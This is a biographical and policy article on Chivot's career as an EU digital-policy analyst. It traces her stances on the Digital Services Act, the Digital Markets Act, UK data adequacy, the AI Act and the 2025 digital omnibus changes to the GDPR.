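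In all these pieces Chivot began with the harm a rule would do to consumers, workers or the European economy, and she expected companies to provide most of the benefits if governments gave them enough freedom. But the article on the French Airbnb is hard to reconcile with her opposition to ex-ante rules. She expected the project to fail partly because the market was no longer open to newcomers. Supporters of ex-ante rules make much the same point about large platforms, and conclude that competition cases come too late.

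When the Commission proposed its two platform laws on 15 December, Chivot responded with a press release headed "the EU Is Shooting Itself in Both Feet", according to the Center for Data Innovation's archive.

### Data transfers to the United Kingdom

Chivot also objected to European isolation in her work on data. In February she warned that the planned "European data spaces", in which organisations would share data under common rules, could shut out foreign cloud companies and force firms to store data in Europe.

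In September she addressed data transfers to the United Kingdom, which would stop following EU law at the end of the year because of Brexit. Personal data can move freely from the EU to a non-EU country if the Commission decides that the country protects the data adequately. Without this "adequacy" decision, companies need other safeguards, such as special contract terms. According to ITIF's summary, Chivot argued that refusing the UK adequacy would make the EU "fall further behind in the digital economy", and that the EU should also make transfers to more countries easier.

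The economic argument is plausible, as companies on both sides depended on these transfers. However, the legal test is whether the other country protects personal data well enough, and economic benefits cannot make up for weak protection. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for transfers to the United States, despite its value to business, largely because of American surveillance law. The Commission decided in June 2021 that the UK's data protection was adequate.

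### The end of the post

No public source gives the date Chivot left the Center. ITIF's staff page now lists her as a former senior policy analyst. The last article on the page is the one on the UK, dated 14 September 2020, and the last event is a discussion of the platform laws on 9 December. These dates don't establish when she left, because her press release on the platform laws came out later, on 15 December.

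Interviews still appeared under her name in early 2021. The latest known one, with Billy Pardo of the company MySize, is dated 26 February in the Center for Data Innovation's archive. Christophe Carugati was writing the Center's submissions on EU policy by 4 February, starting with one on health data, and he took over the interviews in March. The Center could have published Chivot's last interviews some time after she conducted them, so she probably gave up her policy work there between mid-December 2020 and early February 2021.

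## Work for the European People's Party and the European Commission, and the course of the laws since 2021

By October 2021, Chivot was the European People's Party's senior adviser on digital policy, according to an article she published that month in *European View*, the journal of the party's think tank. She could have started the job at any time after leaving the Center.

### A post at the party, not in Parliament

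According to a 2022 GLOBSEC speaker profile, Chivot's job at the European People's Party was to build up its knowledge, visibility and positions on policies affecting the technology sector and the data economy. By 2023 her title also covered economic affairs. According to that year's GLOBSEC profile, she worked on quantum technology and crypto as well, and connected the debate in Brussels with the one in European countries.

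The EPP is separate from the EPP Group in the European Parliament. The party writes common positions for its member parties, some of which are from outside the EU. The Group consists of elected members of Parliament, who propose amendments, negotiate and vote, and it has its own staff. Kai Zenner, for example, took part in the political negotiations on the AI Act as head of office for Axel Voss, a member of the Group, according to Bruegel's *Kai Zenner*. Chivot's post at the party gave her no formal role in such negotiations. The Group's December 2021 call for an end to the "digital Wild West", listed by European Sources Online, was made on behalf of the members of Parliament, and nothing connects her with it.

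### Support for the platform laws

Her October 2021 article, *The new EU rulebook for online platforms* (Chivot, 2021), is the main evidence of what she argued at the EPP. In it, she supported the two laws the Commission had proposed in December 2020. The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and how platforms moderate what users post. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, called "gatekeepers" in the law.

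In 2020 she had opposed ex-ante rules for platforms and issued a hostile press release about the two proposals. Ten months later she wrote of the Commission's competition cases that "fines are just not enough to solve this problem". She attributed the problem to network effects, where a platform becomes more useful as more people join it, so the biggest tend to grow further. She pointed to platforms that impose unfair contract terms on business users, list their own services above competitors' in search results, or buy potential rivals early. She also thought platforms' business models helped spread disinformation, because content that provokes fear or anger keeps people engaged.

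She kept much of her earlier caution. She warned that small firms could not afford heavy compliance costs, and that platforms given very short deadlines to remove illegal posts might delete lawful ones to be safe. She also argued that transparency rules should protect trade secrets and that the search for European "strategic autonomy" should not become protectionism.

She also argued that regulation could not fix Europe's other weaknesses. Only eight of the world's 100 most valuable technology companies were European, against 74 from the United States. Venture capital investment, as a share of the economy, was a tenth of the US level, and only 56% of EU citizens had basic digital skills. She had raised the same problems with investment and skills at the Center, but she now presented them as problems to address alongside new rules.

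It is hard to tell how far her own opinion had changed, because the article reads at least partly as a statement of party policy, much as her 2020 submissions stated the Center's policy. It ends by committing the EPP to help both laws pass. The article does not discuss the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed six months earlier.

### The Commission's advisory group on innovation

The 2023 GLOBSEC profile also lists Chivot as an expert on the Commission's "Innovation Friendly Regulations Advisory Board", correctly called the Innovation Friendly Regulations Advisory Group (IFRAG). The group had 13 independent experts and was active from March 2023 to February 2024. Its task was to assess how new technologies might affect society and the economy, and to advise on rules that would help them spread safely. The Commission unit responsible for the group used an email address named after the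 "innovation principle", which the Center had asked the Commission to follow in 2020.

The group studied virtual worlds (persistent three-dimensional digital environments) and their use by public authorities. Its findings appear in the European Commission's *Emerging digital technologies in the public sector* (2024). The experts thought existing laws, including the AI Act and the two platform laws, would probably be enough in the short and medium term, but they thought changes might be needed later in areas such as biometric data and informed consent.

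The report's eleven authors thanked Chivot and another expert for their input, but both had left early "due to professional reasons". Chivot therefore contributed to the work but is not an author, and the conclusions can't be attributed to her.

### The move to the Commission

Two undated profiles, both online by July 2024, describe Chivot as a policy analyst at the European Commission and her EPP job as a past position. One is from LibertyCon, a conference run by the libertarian organisation Students For Liberty, and the other is from the International Center for Law & Economics.

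The LibertyCon page could suggest that she moved to the Commission as early as spring 2023. The web address of her photograph contains the date April 2023, and Students For Liberty (2023) held the European conference in Lisbon on 22 and 23 April that year. But GLOBSEC still listed her at the EPP for its 2023 forum, so someone may have updated the LibertyCon text after the event. Her early departure from IFRAG would fit a move to the Commission before the end of February 2024, since IFRAG's members were supposed to be independent experts. This is only a guess, because the report does not specify her professional reasons for leaving.

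The International Center for Law & Economics places her in the Commission's "DG Direct program". "DG" normally stands for directorate-general, a Commission department, but none is called "Direct". It is unclear what the programme is or which policies she worked on.

The latest evidence of the Commission post is a November 2025 copy of the same page. Its text had not changed since July 2024, so it is weak evidence that she still held the post.

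Several websites still list the Center as her employer years after she left, including those of IAPP, Bruegel, the European Internet Forum (in its *Speaker profile*) and the European Leadership Network, whose page was still out of date in July 2026. The AI Summit London profile is particularly misleading because it appears under a banner for the June 2024 event. The Center's own staff page correctly lists her as a former analyst.

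### The Digital Markets Act in force

Parliament and the Council adopted the DMA in 2022. It applies to companies with a large turnover or market value whose services have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. These companies may not rank their own products above competitors' or combine personal data from different services without consent, and they must let users install rival app stores. The Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

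ITIF remained opposed to the law. In August 2022, Portuese (2022) argued in *The Digital Markets Act* that the law would increase differences between national rules, impose disproportionate blanket duties and clash with other EU regulations. Chivot had hoped the new platform laws would reduce these differences by replacing scattered national measures with common rules.

The Commission named the first gatekeepers in September 2023, and they had until 7 March 2024 to comply with the main obligations, as Truth on the Market's *DMA* reported. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

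The law required the Commission to review it by 3 May 2026. The review had to consider whether digital markets had become fairer and easier to enter, and how the law had affected consumers and business users, especially small firms. The Commission began gathering opinions in July 2025 and included a question about AI services. The effect on small firms had been one of Chivot's main concerns in 2021, when she stressed that many of them depend on the large platforms for customers.

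### The AI Act as adopted

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses, such as inferring the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment and in assessing creditworthiness. These duties largely follow the White Paper's list, with risk management added.

The law is also closer to the White Paper than to the Center's alternative on timing, because developers have to meet the requirements before sale, even if no one has shown harm to consumers. However, the checks are lighter than the Center and ITIF had feared. Most providers of systems for the listed high-risk uses can assess their own systems. Outside testing is mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed it, such as many medical devices.

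The AI Act also covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and were not part of the White Paper's plan. Companies that provide the most powerful of these models have extra duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, includes loss of human control among those risks.

The AI Act's bans applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later.

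### The plan to delay the high-risk rules

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act and the GDPR in a package called the "digital omnibus". EPICENTER's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) describes the package's aims as less duplication and paperwork, especially for small and medium-sized firms, along with simpler reporting of data breaches and clearer rules on cookies.

The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk duties because the technical standards for meeting them were late. Under its plan, the duties would start some months after the standards or other guidance became available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In 2020, ITIF had pointed to a similar problem with medical devices.

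In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a delay but made the two latest dates fixed, so companies no longer had to guess when the Commission would declare the standards ready. Both institutions still had to approve the agreement in formal votes.

Critics of the delay answer that employers and lenders already use such systems, so people lose up to sixteen months of protection in those areas. A later start may also let more systems avoid the duties even after they take effect, because the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless the developer later changes their design significantly. The case for waiting is still reasonable, since a company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement nobody has specified. But the delay helps only if the standards are ready by the new dates.

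### The GDPR proposals and the five reforms of 2019

The GDPR part of the package moved more slowly, and Parliament and Council were still discussing it when they reached the AI agreement. It deals with several provisions Chivot and Castro had criticised, but adopts little of what they asked for:

| What Chivot and Castro urged in 2019 | What the Commission proposed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| An EU body that authorises data use in the public interest | No such body |
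| Reuse of data where the risk to people is minimal | Easier reuse for scientific research, including commercial research, and confirmation that "legitimate interests" can justify using personal data for AI; no general permission for low-risk reuse |
| No general right to human review, and the same standards for people and software | Wider use of automated decisions under contracts; the right to human review stays |
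| Only basic information about how a system works | No change to the duty to explain the logic of an automated decision |
| Fines in proportion to harm and fault | No change to the fines |

The proposal comes closest to the 2019 reform on data for AI. A company could rely on its legitimate interests to train or run an AI system, if these outweighed the interests of the people concerned. It would have to limit the data it used and let anyone object without giving a reason. Some regulators already accepted this legal ground for AI, so the main gain would be certainty. The proposal is broader than the 2019 reform in that the risk to people would not have to be minimal, but it keeps the general rule against reusing data for an incompatible purpose.

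The change to Article 22 would matter most to the bank in the earlier loan example. The contract exception covers only "necessary" decisions, and it is disputed whether an automated decision can be necessary if an employee could make it instead. Under the Commission's text it can, so a bank would be less likely to need a person in every decision. The bank would still have to provide one for applicants who asked for a review, and Chivot and Castro objected mainly to the cost of those reviews.

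Meanwhile, the EU's Court of Justice had strengthened the rights that the 2019 proposal would have narrowed. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a decision. The AI Act moves EU law further from the proposal by adding a separate right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, even when a person takes the final decision.

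Chivot was a Commission policy analyst by July 2024, but the Commission employs tens of thousands of people, and no public source links her to the 2025 package. The similarities are not evidence of her influence either, since business groups and several governments had made the same complaints about the GDPR for years.

### Objections to the changes

The strongest opposition has been to a Commission proposal that was not among the five reforms. It would specify that information is not personal data for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another company could. The Commission says this follows a court ruling from September 2025. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the change because they thought it went well beyond the ruling and would weaken protection. A company that decided it could not identify anyone would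 no longer have to apply the GDPR to the data, and people would struggle to find out whether the company was right.

The Austrian privacy group noyb also objects to the provisions on AI. It argues that they favour one technology over others, and that a right to object is of little use to people who do not know that a developer has their data. The second problem seems serious for models trained on text from across the internet, because the developer often has no direct contact with the people mentioned in it.

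More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed the package before its publication, calling it a major rollback of digital rights. Some also complained that the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment.

EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, has the opposite worry and subtitled its paper "Simpler Rules, Same Regulatory Weight". The subtitle fairly describes the effect on automated loans, where a bank would have more freedom to use software but the same duties to review and explain its decisions.
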